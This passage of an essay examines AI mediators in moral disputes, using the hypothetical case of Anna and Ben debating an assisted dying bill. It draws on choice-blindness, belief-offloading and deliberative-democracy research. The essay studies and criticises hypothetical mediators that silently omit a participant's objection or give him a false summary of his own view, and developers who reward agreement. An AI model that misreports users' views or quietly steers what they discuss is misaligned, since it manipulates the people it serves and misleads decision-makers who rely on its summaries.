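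But accepting a description of oneself does not always make it true. Taylor also thought that people's accounts of themselves can be distorted. If the woman says she never cared about the promotion but lies awake thinking about it, she is wrong.

The two views differ on how the false summary might affect Ben. Suppose he accepts it, campaigns for stricter panels for a year, and finds that he no longer minds the thought of a doctor helping someone to die. Someone who thinks values are there to be discovered can agree that Ben has changed, but will say that the summary was false when he heard it and that something else changed him afterwards. On Taylor's view, accepting the summary may have helped to make it true. In that case, the mediator's developers couldn't defend the summary by pointing out that Ben now agrees with it.

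Each picture probably fits some of Ben's values. He may have held his view about doctors for thirty years without ever considering how many pressured deaths in a thousand he would tolerate. A mediator that asks for this number may be making him choose one, and how it asks could affect his choice.

### Moral and practical arguments

Psychologists have measured one change in how people see their own attitudes, called de-moralisation. A person's moral conviction about an issue weakens, so the issue seems less a matter of right and wrong. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether moral and practical arguments affect moral conviction differently (*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, 2022).

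Their participants, all from the United States, read about technology for crime surveillance in the first experiment and about hiring algorithms in the other two. The control group read only a neutral description. Everyone else read the same description, followed by arguments against the technology and a factual example. Some read moral arguments that the technology was harmful, unfair or a violation of liberty, while others read nonmoral arguments that it was expensive and inefficient. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they supported the technology and how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs. In the first two experiments, they had also answered these questions a week earlier.

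The table shows how each message changed the ratings compared with the control message, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2,151 people) | Moral, about harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1 | Moral, about liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1 | Nonmoral | −0.43 | −0.10 (not significant) |
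| 2 (1,590 people) | Moral, about harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2 | Nonmoral | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3 (1,015 people) | Moral, about harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3 | Nonmoral | −0.67 | −0.20 |

Both kinds of message turned people against the technology to a similar degree, but the moral messages strengthened moral conviction and the nonmoral message slightly weakened it. The largest drop had an effect size of 0.20, which means that about 58% of the control group would have more moral conviction than the average reader of the nonmoral message. In the third experiment, the nonmoral message made people more certain and more extreme in their position, even as they came to see it as less of a moral matter.

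They may have been right. Someone who has just decided to oppose hiring algorithms because the algorithms cost too much can truthfully say that morality has little to do with it. People have to interpret their own attitudes to answer the questions about moral conviction, so their answers cannot show whether their values changed or only how they describe them.

The third experiment also tested willingness to compromise. Participants read about two political candidates who agreed with them about the algorithm. One refused to compromise and the other was willing to make concessions. Participants said how likely they were to support each, then did the same for two managers. Then they played a game for money against someone with the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they had a deal only if they chose the same one.

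The moral message made people less willing to compromise. Compared with the control group, its readers gave more support to the uncompromising candidate (*d* = 0.22) and the uncompromising manager (0.15), and offered their opponents less in the game (−0.16). The nonmoral message did not reliably make people more willing to compromise. Its readers did not differ significantly from the control group in their support for the compromising candidate or manager, or in what they offered in the game, and all three differences were smaller than 0.1. They were, however, more willing than readers of the moral message to work with the compromising manager (0.25). In this experiment, practical arguments avoided the harm that moral ones did but were no better than a neutral description, which gives developers little reason to expect that de-moralising a dispute will bring people together.

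These results may not apply directly to Anna and Ben, because the messages gave only one side, most participants had not thought about these technologies for long, and no mediator took part. Participants also answered immediately after reading, so the changes might have faded by the next day.

It is also unclear whether a question about safeguards resembles the moral messages or the nonmoral one. "Can the health service afford the panels?" is like the nonmoral message. "How many vulnerable people would come under pressure?" is just as factual, but it is about harm, as the moral messages were, and it might strengthen Ben's moral conviction instead of de-moralising the dispute.

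A practical argument may also fail to move someone whose attitude is already moral. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, Luttrell and colleagues (2019) gave people arguments against their existing attitudes. The more someone based an attitude on moral concerns, the better moral arguments worked compared with nonmoral ones. When the attitude had less of a moral basis, nonmoral arguments worked better. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found no overall advantage for either kind of message, perhaps because few people already had strong moral views about hiring algorithms. If Ben's attitude is mainly moral, evidence about panels may not change it. To get him to reconsider, a mediator might do better to ask what he thinks a doctor owes to a dying patient who begs for help.

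Even if a mediator could weaken Ben's moral conviction, that might not be an improvement. People with moral convictions tend to be angrier and less tolerant towards opponents, as Kodapanakkal and colleagues note, but they also take more part in politics. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, whose chatbot aims to clarify people's values, warn against "treating weakened conviction as epistemic improvement". And if Ben shares his view of doctors with his church or with other nurses on his ward, losing it may change how he sees his place among them.

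### Defending answers people never gave

In the false summary, the mediator gives Ben a wrong account of what he has said. He may not notice, since people in experiments on "choice blindness" miss about half of such errors.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles, and others rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime. When they turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had stuck to the clipboard, revealing reversed versions of some statements. A participant who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out three answers,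 two of them reversed. The experimenter summed up each answer with a question such as "so you do agree that...?" and asked them to explain it.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, either immediately or when the experimenter later asked whether anything had seemed wrong. 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when people had chosen an extreme of the scale, 1 or 9, they missed the reversal 31% of the time. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

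In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) then tested whether the new opinions last. They ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, on topics such as whether the state should take over the running of schools. Participants marked their answers on a tablet and then went over four of them with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of those four to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only confirmed the answers on the screen, while the other half also explained them. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later, before the researchers revealed the trick.

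| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that participants accepted | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Accepted answers: view on the opposite side minutes later | 73% | 67% |
| Accepted answers: view on the opposite side a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Unaltered answers: view on the opposite side a week later | 12% | 17% |

People were more likely to accept an altered answer if they had felt unsure of the original, so the accepted answers may include many opinions that would have changed anyway. A fairer comparison also counts the altered answers that participants corrected. By that count, about 26% of altered answers in the first experiment and 27% in the second had changed sides a week later, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered ones. Altering answers therefore had an effect a week later, but a smaller one than the table suggests. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those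 who had also explained it moved about 10 points further towards it on a 100-point scale.

A false summary resembles the trick in some ways. Ben hears a claim about what he thinks from a source he expects to be accurate, and the mediator may then ask him to elaborate. If he explains at length why the safeguards are what matters to him, he is doing what the participants who moved furthest did. But unlike the participants, who marked a scale once, he has spent an hour arguing for his view, Anna heard him, and he can check the transcript. However, the summary drops one of his two objections without reversing the other, and an omission may be harder to notice than a reversal. The experiments show that people can fail to notice a false account of their own views, but not how often this would happen in mediation.

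The silent selection might have a similar effect without the mediator saying anything false. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which people favoured a cause more strongly the more arguments they gave for it. Ben spends an hour giving reasons to worry about safeguards and none explaining why doctors should not help people die. By the end, he may think the reasons he has been giving are his main ones.

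These results fit neither picture of values well. If people could simply look up their own values, we would not expect so many to defend the opposite of what they had just said. Hall and colleagues resist the reply that such opinions are not real, because it would mean that half of Sweden has no view on the most visible moral issues of the day. But if people's values were whatever they accepted as a description of themselves, more of the changes should have lasted. A week later, before anyone had told participants about the trick, they no longer took the side opposite their original answer on most of the questions where they had accepted a reversed one. Something about these people had stayed the same, even though they could not always tell when an experimenter misreported it.

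### When the suggestion comes from an AI

An AI system can also influence people's opinions without misreporting them. Earlier research found that an autocomplete system could change both what people wrote and the attitudes they later reported. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how this might happen when a writing assistant's suggestions favour one side. Participants seemed to be in control because they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they could choose from. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its strongest implications are for assistants that take sides. However, a mediator could filter ideas in the same way without supporting or opposing the bill. For example, Ben might agree with every sentence it writes about safeguards but never see one about doctors.

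A further worry is belief offloading, which Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define as using an outside resource, intentionally or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. They give three conditions:

1. The person holds the belief partly because of what the system said or how it framed the matter.
2. The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
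3. The belief lasts and goes on guiding what the person thinks and does.

In an example from Guingrich and colleagues, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food, and it recommends Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to seem, even to themselves, like the sort of person who shops there. A false summary could affect Ben in the same way. He might accept that only the safeguards divide him from Anna, sign a joint statement that says so, and a year later describe himself as someone who never objected in principle. Guingrich and colleagues add that a change in one belief can lead to changes in related beliefs. Ben might reconsider whether doctors may take part in executions, although nobody has raised the subject. They also stress that a person can meet the first condition and still feel that they made up their own mind.

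The paper is conceptual, so it does not show how often any of this happens. Its definition also covers help that most people would welcome. Suppose Ben really has a threshold and has never noticed. The mediator asks a good question, and he realises that pressure is what troubles him. He acts on this realisation, and it lasts. This meets all three conditions, as the false summary does. In both cases the mediator influenced what Ben believes about himself. To tell them apart, we need to know whether it clarified his view or implanted a new one.

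### An AI that mostly asks questions

A mediator might avoid implanting views if it asked questions and left the answers to the user. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot of this kind on 1,173 people in the United States. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and federal funding for public broadcasting. Before a ten-minute discussion in groups of three, some participants spent seven minutes reflecting on their view with the chatbot. For the same length of time, others either wrote about their view alone, guided by the same three questions, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot's instructions forbade it to persuade participants or to praise or criticise their positions.

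Groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, as scored by a language model for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that only wrote. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, as Anna and Ben do. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

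The chatbot also changed when people revised their opinions. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by about the same total amount and in the same general directions in all three conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. The result is fair evidence against a push towards one side, but steering that moved some people one way and others the opposite way would go undetected. The ratings also don't show whether people who kept the same position had changed their reasons for it.

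The study did not measure whether participants came to know their own values better. In surveys, they reported how certain they were, how well they understood the policy, how prepared they felt, and how well they could understand and empathise with opponents. Chatbot users also said whether the conversation had helped them think more carefully about their position. A user could have adopted a reason that was not theirs, sincerely said yes, and then argued for that reason well enough to score highly in the discussion.

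A study could test whether people's descriptions of what matters to them predict their judgements. Before and after a conversation with the mediator, participants would write a description and judge a set of invented laws, including one under which no patient ever feels pressure. Other people would then use each description to guess the judgements the participant made before the conversation. If the later description produced more accurate guesses, the conversation would have clarified values the participant already had. If it produced less accurate guesses but fitted the participant's later judgements, the conversation had probably changed the participant's values or created new ones.

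Even the chatbot's non-directive instructions could lead it to pass over Ben's objection. It may ask once about the main consideration behind a view, but once one is clear, it is told not to keep asking for more reasons on the same side. This is sensible in a short conversation because it stops people from just piling up arguments for what they already think. The instructions also suggest questions such as "How would this work in practice?" and require the chatbot to move towards a summary of the user's view in the last two minutes. If Ben mentioned the safeguards first, the chatbot might spend its seven minutes on how the panels would work, and the doctors might never come up.

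### Would Ben still endorse the new description?

One way to tell clarification from implantation is to ask whether a person would still endorse the new description of their view after learning how it was produced and seeing the alternatives. Ben would learn which questions the mediator had asked, which of his remarks it had left out and what its developers had rewarded. He would also see other descriptions of his view, including one in his own earlier words, and say which he accepts. The philosopher John Christman proposed a similar condition for desires in 1991. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person would not have resisted the way it developed, had they paid attention to it.

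The table applies this endorsement test to four invented cases. In each, the mediator has told Ben that he and Anna disagree only about the safeguards.

| What happened | What Ben says once he knows | Does the test give the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| He always had a threshold, and the mediator helped him notice it | "Yes, pressure is what worries me." | Yes |
| The mediator dropped his objection of principle, and he did not notice | "No, I still think doctors must never do this." | Yes |
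| The mediator dropped his objection, and he has defended the new description for a year | "Yes, that is my view now." | Unclear |
| The description is accurate, but he is furious that the developers rewarded agreement | "No, I don't trust anything it told me." | No |

The year-long case is difficult because people can hold on to a belief after learning that it had no good basis. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students false scores for telling genuine suicide notes from invented ones, then told them the scores were meaningless. Students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. Ben might be holding on to the new description in the same way, or he might have thought hard about dying patients during that year and changed his mind for reasons he can explain. The test cannot easily distinguish these possibilities,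 but it would help to ask him for his reasons and see whether they still convince him when he rereads his old objection.

On Taylor's view, there is a further difficulty. The Ben who takes the test has already been living with the new description, so his answer is one more self-interpretation and not a report from some untouched part of him. This makes the test less like checking a blood type, but it doesn't make it useless. If values are there to be discovered, Ben's informed endorsement is evidence that the description is accurate. If Taylor is right, endorsing it with full knowledge is also part of how Ben makes it his own. Neither would excuse the mediator for having misreported him. (Whether an influence was manipulative is a different question from whether its result now belongs to the person.)

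The angry Ben fails the test because of his opinion of the developers, not because the description is wrong. It would be fairer to have him compare the descriptions before telling him who wrote each one. If he chooses the mediator's description and rejects it only after learning its source, he may be reacting to the source. He could also have a good reason to reexamine the description, since its author had an incentive to leave something out.

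The alternatives need as much care as the explanation. If the mediator writes them, Ben is in the position of the participants in *Reactive Writers*, who could judge only what the AI showed them. The mediator could offer "worried about the panels", "worried about training" and "worried about relatives", and he might honestly choose one. As a simple precaution, he could write down his view and his reasons before the conversation starts. He would not have to treat this first version as more authentic, since he may have written it in a hurry or in anger, but the mediator's later choice of questions could not have shaped it.

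Nobody seems to have run this test on people whose views a mediator has redescribed. The choice-blindness experiments came close, because the researchers eventually told participants what had happened. But Strandberg and colleagues did this only after the final questionnaire, so their results do not show whether people returned to their original opinions once they knew.

Until somebody does this, failing the test should count for more than passing it. If Ben calmly rejects the new description after seeing it beside his own words, the mediator can't credibly claim to have clarified his view. If he accepts it, the mediator may have clarified his view, or he may have grown used to the new description. The result is probably most reliable before he starts defending that description, because the people who explained an altered answer moved furthest towards it.

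## Does an agreement reached this way have democratic legitimacy?

Suppose a parliamentary committee arranges a thousand conversations about the assisted dying bill, each between two citizens and an AI mediator, and reads their joint statements before making a recommendation. Anna and Ben have signed this one: "The bill should pass if the safeguards keep pressured deaths below 2%." If the bill becomes law, people who have never met Ben will have to live under it, whatever he comes to think of the mediator's description of his view. If the law's opponents ask why they should accept it, can the committee point to Anna and Ben's statement?

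### Reasons that people can give each other

A law binds the people who voted against it, so they can reasonably ask what gives it authority over them. Deliberative democrats think a decision has authority if the people it binds could reason about it together on fair terms, and that winning a vote is not enough. *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (Cohen, 1989) gives the best-known version of this idea, which is that an outcome is legitimate if and only if it could be "the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". This is a standard for judging how people reach a decision. It doesn't require a whole country to agree, and Cohen allows a vote when discussion ends without consensus.

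In Cohen's ideal, the participants are free, so no prior authority dictates their conclusion. They reason, so a proposal succeeds or fails because of the arguments for it, regardless of who is behind it. They are also equals, and each can put issues on the agenda, propose solutions and criticise others' proposals.

Habermas (1998) similarly argues that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it in a "practical discourse", a discussion of what people ought to do. He presents this as a correction to Kant, who asked each person to test a rule alone by imagining everyone else's situation. Habermas thinks Kant's test works only when people's lives and interests are much alike, and that otherwise each person has to test the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. A mediator that decides for Ben that the question about doctors can wait indefinitely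 is like Kant's solitary reasoner, because it guesses what matters to Ben instead of finding out through the discussion.

In the silent selection, nobody threatens Ben, and he and Anna exchange good reasons about safeguards. But the process fails the condition of equal access to the agenda. A defender of the mediator could reply that Ben was free to interrupt, and that Anna's principle, that dying people should decide for themselves, never came up either. But Cohen requires real as well as formal equality, and the mediator chooses every question and drafts the statement. The omission also favors Anna, because the statement makes the bill depend only on pressure. It therefore assumes her side of the moral argument, that a doctor may help someone who is under no pressure, and she never has to defend it.

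In the false summary, the agreement isn't properly reasoned either, because each of them signs with false information about what the other accepts.

One bad conversation doesn't make a law illegitimate. Ben's objection can still reach Parliament through newspapers, churches, medical associations and his own MP, and deliberative legitimacy depends on the whole public debate. But the committee can't use the joint statement as evidence that people like Ben had their say.

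### The case for leaving principles aside

Deliberative democrats don't want people to argue about every moral difference. The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, hold that citizens owe reasons to the people their laws bind. Under their principle of the economy of moral disagreement, people defending a policy should also look for the justification that minimises their differences with their opponents. An MP who supports the bill could defend it by describing the suffering of dying patients, which Ben also cares about, without claiming that there is nothing special about human life.

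Gutmann and Thompson go further in *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 4*, saying that a bioethics commission may choose to concentrate on issues where it can reach a reasonable consensus and avoid those more likely to polarise people. The mediator does something similar when it starts with the safeguards. They also think deliberation can help people distinguish conflicts between incompatible values from disputes that are easier to resolve, such as misunderstandings. A good factual question does this. If Anna and Ben learn that they would both like every patient to have an independent advocate, they have made progress without either of them giving anything up.

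But economising on disagreement is meant to show respect, and Anna can't choose the justification that rejects least of Ben's view without knowing that view. Gutmann and Thompson say that how well a commission recognises the competing values at stake matters at least as much as the conclusion it reaches. They also distinguish two disputes about eligibility for health care. If the dispute is only about cost, principles of justice add nothing, but if a policy would exclude immigrants, avoiding arguments about justice is unlikely to produce a satisfactory answer. A mediator that never asks about doctors can't identify which kind of dispute it is handling.

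A second defence comes from Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), which argues that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. Two judges might order a landlord to return a deposit, one because keeping it was unfair and the other because tenants need to be able to rely on contracts. Sunstein regards such agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for very different people to show respect for one another.

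Anna and Ben could reach this kind of agreement about the advocates. Ben wants them because they would protect lonely patients, and Anna wants them because they would help patients get what they have asked for. Sunstein's account doesn't require anyone to say that the principles have been left out, and colleagues often omit them by tacit understanding. Even if the mediator didn't disclose its selection, Ben would lose little by signing a recommendation for advocates, since he would still sign it if someone reminded him about the doctors.

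The statement about the bill is different, because an incompletely theorised agreement requires each party to have their own reason to accept the outcome. Ben has no reason to accept a bill that lets doctors help people die. People can agree to set their principles aside only if they know they are doing so, and Ben signed only because he lost sight of his objection or because the mediator told him that he and Anna agree. Telling him what the mediator left out would probably end the agreement.

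Political theorists have worried that agreements without shared principles will not last. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, report that advocates of mediation disagree, citing their experience of agreements that held. But the mediators they describe may forbid participants to conceal information, and they think it crucial for each side to recognise the other's moral position as legitimate. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about agreements in which one side's moral position has disappeared.

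### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose meta-consensus, a more modest aim than agreement on values, facts or policies. The parties agree on what a reasonable disagreement about these things would include. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek 2007) presents meta-consensus as one of the results that genuine deliberation ought to produce. It comes in three kinds, and the last column of the table shows what Anna and Ben might sign.

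| Meta-consensus | What the parties agree on | A possible joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Which values are legitimate, though not which should come first | "Respecting a dying person's choice and refusing to let doctors help end a life are both serious moral positions." |
| Epistemic | Which disputed factual beliefs are credible and relevant | "Estimates of 0.5% and 5% are both reasonable, partly because we count pressure differently." |
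| Preference | What the options are | "Parliament could keep the present law, pass the bill, or consider a version in which doctors take no part." |

Anna and Ben still disagree about the bill after signing all three statements, but the committee learns much more from these than from the earlier one. The last option, a law without doctors, appears only because Ben's objection has been stated. He might dislike that law just as much, but someone can now ask him.

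A dialogue on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado in the 1990s shows how hard the first kind of meta-consensus can be to reach. Between 60 and 70 people, including gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights, met monthly and later weekly to advise the state government. One activist refused to go on until the group faced the need to shift the discussion "from a moral issue to a public health issue". A Christian participant answered that people would go on endangering themselves unless it was a moral issue. The participants therefore disagreed about whether their dispute was over morals or facts. A mediator who opened with infection rates would have taken the activists' side, perhaps without noticing, just as opening with sexual ethics would have favored their opponents.

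From the beginning, everyone in the room wanted to reduce suffering and death. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, this shared interest didn't get them past the impasse, which suggests that a mediator may not succeed by telling Anna and Ben that they both want to protect vulnerable people. A long confrontation helped, in which each side realised that it would not change the other's values. Their written agreement said that prevention methods should suit a "range of moral perspectives", and they accepted both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for the gay community. The activists still objected to the moral education, and the Christians still objected to the explicit material.

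This is only one success, it took far more than an hour, and Dryzek and Niemeyer rely on reports from two people, one of whom was the mediator. But it shows that people can agree on policy while still openly disagreeing about a moral question. The mediator also didn't insist on discussing everything. After the agreement, when an argument about whether being gay was a choice threatened to escalate, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

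Manipulation can itself produce meta-consensus. Suppose the mediator arranges the options from loosest to strictest: the bill with weaker safeguards, the bill as it stands, the bill with stronger safeguards, and no bill. Ben prefers each option to the one before, so his ranking fits the scale perfectly, as would that of someone who cared only about safeguards. A committee that looked only at rankings might conclude that everyone saw the choice as being about strictness.

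Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that something similar happened in Australia's debate about becoming a republic. Monarchists joined republicans who wanted a directly elected president in attacking the proposal as a "politician's republic". Before a group of citizens deliberated, their preferences divided mainly over how elitist the options were. Afterwards they divided over whether to have a republic or a monarchy, which was what the vote was supposed to be about. If Dryzek and Niemeyer are right, campaigners had made elitism the main issue for these citizens, and discussion let them replace it.

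### Conflict and technique

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that consensus should be the aim. In a passage that Dryzek and Niemeyer quote, she calls the attempt to reach a universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy", because it can hide one group's domination of another behind appeals to reason. She wants people to treat their opponents as adversaries with a right to fight for their position, rather than as enemies. On this view, Ben's anger when the conversation turns to doctors is a normal part of politics, and a mediator that prevents it also prevents the argument that mattered.

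Mouffe's objection applies to the silent selection and the false summary, but much less to the open offer, which leaves Ben free to pursue the moral dispute. Her view also helps the committee only a little, because she says little about how people who continue to disagree should make a decision. She accepts that democracy needs some consensus, but expects it to be "conflictual", always open to challenge. Anna and Ben's three-part statement could qualify if either of them could reopen it.

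Mouffe distrusts Habermas's hopes for agreement, but his early work supports a related criticism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains, he criticised technocracy, or government by experts and bureaucrats, by separating two kinds of action. In "work", people choose efficient means to an end. In "interaction", they coordinate their actions through shared norms. How to train a panel to notice coercion is a question about work. Whether helping patients to die belongs among a doctor's duties is a question about the norms by which doctors and patients live together, which better training can't answer. Habermas's distinction leaves people free to ask the first question, but gives them a reason not to accept its answer as an answer to the second.

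### When each side finds its own facts

Factual reframing might also fail to produce agreement. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that research often prolongs disputes about values. He describes an "excess of objectivity", in which nature is so complicated that people with different values can each assemble a respectable body of facts, and more research gives both sides more facts to choose from.

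One of his cases concerns genetically modified maize. In 2001 the microbial ecologist Ignacio Chapela and his graduate student David Quist reported in *Nature* that engineered genes had spread into native maize in Mexico, although the government had banned the modified crop. The finding suggested that the industry could not control the spread of its crops' genes, even into the varieties that are the original source of the world's genetic diversity in maize. One scientist called the paper "trash and indefensible". Each side accused the other of serving either the biotechnology industry or the campaign against it.

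Sarewitz compares two scientists who commented on Quist and Chapela's paper. Wayne Parrott, who engineered crops, judged it by the standards of genetic engineering. He said that Quist and Chapela had used the wrong enzyme and extraction procedure and had not followed a preliminary test with a more reliable one, so the paper was worthless. Allison Snow, who studied how genes move between cultivated and wild plants, also found fault with the methods. She thought the second half of the paper, about where the genes had landed, was weak, but she considered the first half well supported. She was struck that grain from a local shop, imported from the United States as animal feed, was genetically modified and that people were planting it.

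Parrott and Snow agreed about some of the flaws, but they wanted to know different things. Parrott worked on modifying the plant successfully, while Snow studied what it did afterward. Sarewitz thinks the argument would have continued even without any conflicts of interest, because Parrott's discipline already fitted the value of controlling organisms for human benefit, and Snow's fitted a concern with consequences that nobody can predict. Similarly, Anna could cite how rarely panels find coercion, and Ben could cite surveys in which dying patients say they feel like a burden. Both could be right, and another study might give each of them more evidence to cite.

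Sarewitz's examples don't prove that research made the disputes worse, since bitter disputes also attract more research. He admits that the agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals looks like a success for science, though he gives much of the credit to willing diplomats and to a manufacturer that had found substitutes. His argument is strongest for disputes in which people want different things, and those are also the disputes where double crux helps least.

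Sarewitz's remedy reverses the mediator's usual order. In a deadlocked controversy, he suggests a "quiet period" for scientific debate while people argue about values first. Anyone who made a scientific claim in public deliberation during that time would also have to state their values and interests. Once people had agreed on some goals, research could help them get there. This might not suit Anna and Ben if they share a threshold and have never looked at the evidence. But Sarewitz gives a good reason not to assume that the facts should always come first.

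### Who gains from the choice of question?

Choosing what people discuss is a form of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three forms. The most visible is winning an open dispute. The second is keeping an issue off the agenda so that no dispute takes place, and the third is shaping what people want or believe so that they have no complaint to raise. A mediator that silently selects what people discuss exercises the second form. If Ben comes to believe the false summary, the mediator has exercised the third.

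Lukes did not think power requires a deliberate plan, so his account can apply to an AI mediator whatever its developers intended. His third form of power is hard to prove because it depends on what people would have thought without it, and a theorist can too easily decide that those who disagree with him must have been misled. Ben's case offers better evidence than usual, since he stated his objection before the mediator asked its first question.

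Experts gain influence when the question is about safeguards, and they should, because psychiatrists, statisticians and specialists in domestic abuse know things about panels that Ben doesn't. Gutmann and Thompson accept that citizens must often rely on experts, provided that the experts explain themselves in terms citizens can understand and citizens have some independent reason to trust them. But a nurse who thinks that ending lives is no part of medicine has nothing to contribute to an estimate of pressure. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that when science stands in for deeper political questions in public arguments, it is often a poor substitute, partly because scientific debates tend to admit only people with credentials.

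People lose standing if their reasons are non-consequentialist, meaning that they do not depend on the law's effects. This includes some supporters of the bill, such as someone who believes that the dying have a right to help whatever happens to others. The factual test is uneven in a different way, since evidence about pressure can change Anna's position but not Ben's. Ben may therefore leave the conversation with his opinion unchanged and still find that it has no weight in the statement.

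Sarewitz describes international trade rules with this effect. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country could restrict imports of genetically modified food only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment. Yet in many European countries, a majority of people surveyed said they would not buy such food even if they knew it was safe, good for the environment and cheaper. They worried about secretive decisions, the motives of multinational companies and the future of European farming. These concerns could not count in a debate about risk, and nobody in that debate had to defend open trade, the value that the rules promoted.

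An agenda can also be too narrow when everyone means well. In the early 1990s, Oregon had to decide which treatments to fund under Medicaid. A commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by costs and benefits, and placed capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and produced a list that most observers thought was better. But some participants thought the rationing itself was unjust, because only poor people depended on the programme and some of them would lose out to others. The remedy was a bigger budget, which was outside the agenda that the meetings had agreed on.

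Gutmann and Thompson report that the objection eventually had an effect. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money. A restricted agenda therefore need not keep an objection out permanently, as long as the people in the room can state it and somebody with authority hears it. But the committee reading Anna and Ben's statement wouldn't hear Ben's objection.

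Deliberative democrats exclude some reasons too. Gutmann and Thompson think that people who want to impose a law on others must give reasons the others can understand, so they would not accept Ben's case for forbidding Anna's choice if it rested on divine revelation alone. But he can also argue about trust between patients and doctors, or about what medicine is for. The participants should decide through discussion whether his reasons are good enough, and the mediator shouldn't settle that for them by choosing the topic.

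### One model in a thousand conversations

Human mediators also leave things out, but a thousand of them are unlikely to all leave out the same thing. Suppose 300 of the committee's 1,000 conversations include an objection of principle, and human mediators drop a fifth of these objections for unrelated reasons. The committee will still see about 240 of them, in all their variety. A single AI model could have the same error rate but drop every objection put in religious terms. If 60 people put theirs that way, the committee again sees 240 objections, but it never learns that anyone had a religious one.

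Sarewitz's account of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, shows how uniform sources can make a conclusion look more secure than it is. The site's safety depended on how much water flowed through the rock. Early estimates were between 4 and 10 millimetres a year, but further research for the US Department of Energy lowered them to between 0.1 and 1. Studies over the next 12 years supported the lower range. The department was responsible for developing the site and wanted the project to continue. Outside reviewers then pushed it to drill a tunnel. Scientists found traces of Cold War bomb tests in water 300 metres down, which meant that some water had got there in under 50 years. Seven outside experts put the likely range at 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

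This could happen without anyone cheating, because the department's scientists had little incentive to ask whether the low figure was wrong. (Later attempts to reproduce the water analysis gave inconsistent results, so the figure may have been less mistaken than it first seemed.) The committee could make a similar error if it treated a thousand statements from one model as a thousand independent findings. If most of them mention only safeguards, that may reflect the public's concerns or the model's questions. If MPs and newspapers then describe the dispute as one about safeguards, people who object on principle may conclude that they are almost alone.

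Nobody has yet measured whether models steer disputes in this way. Using a single model also has an advantage, because the committee could test it beforehand and its developers could correct a fault in every later conversation at once, which nobody can do with a thousand human mediators.

### Public decisions and private disputes

Two sisters who own a café disagree about whether it is wrong to serve meat. They are tired of arguing, so they ask a mediator to leave the ethics aside and help them work out whether a vegetarian menu would be profitable. There is nothing wrong with this, because each sister knows what she has set aside and can bring it up again, and the result binds only them. If serving meat turns out to be more profitable and the sister who objects to it gives in, she knows she has accepted a compromise and hasn't lost the moral argument.

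Both sisters can also leave the business, which protects them from a bad agreement. But people who can leave easily may not take joint reasoning seriously, as Cohen points out in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009). His example is a firm that has little reason to deliberate with its workers about labour standards because it can easily move its investment elsewhere.

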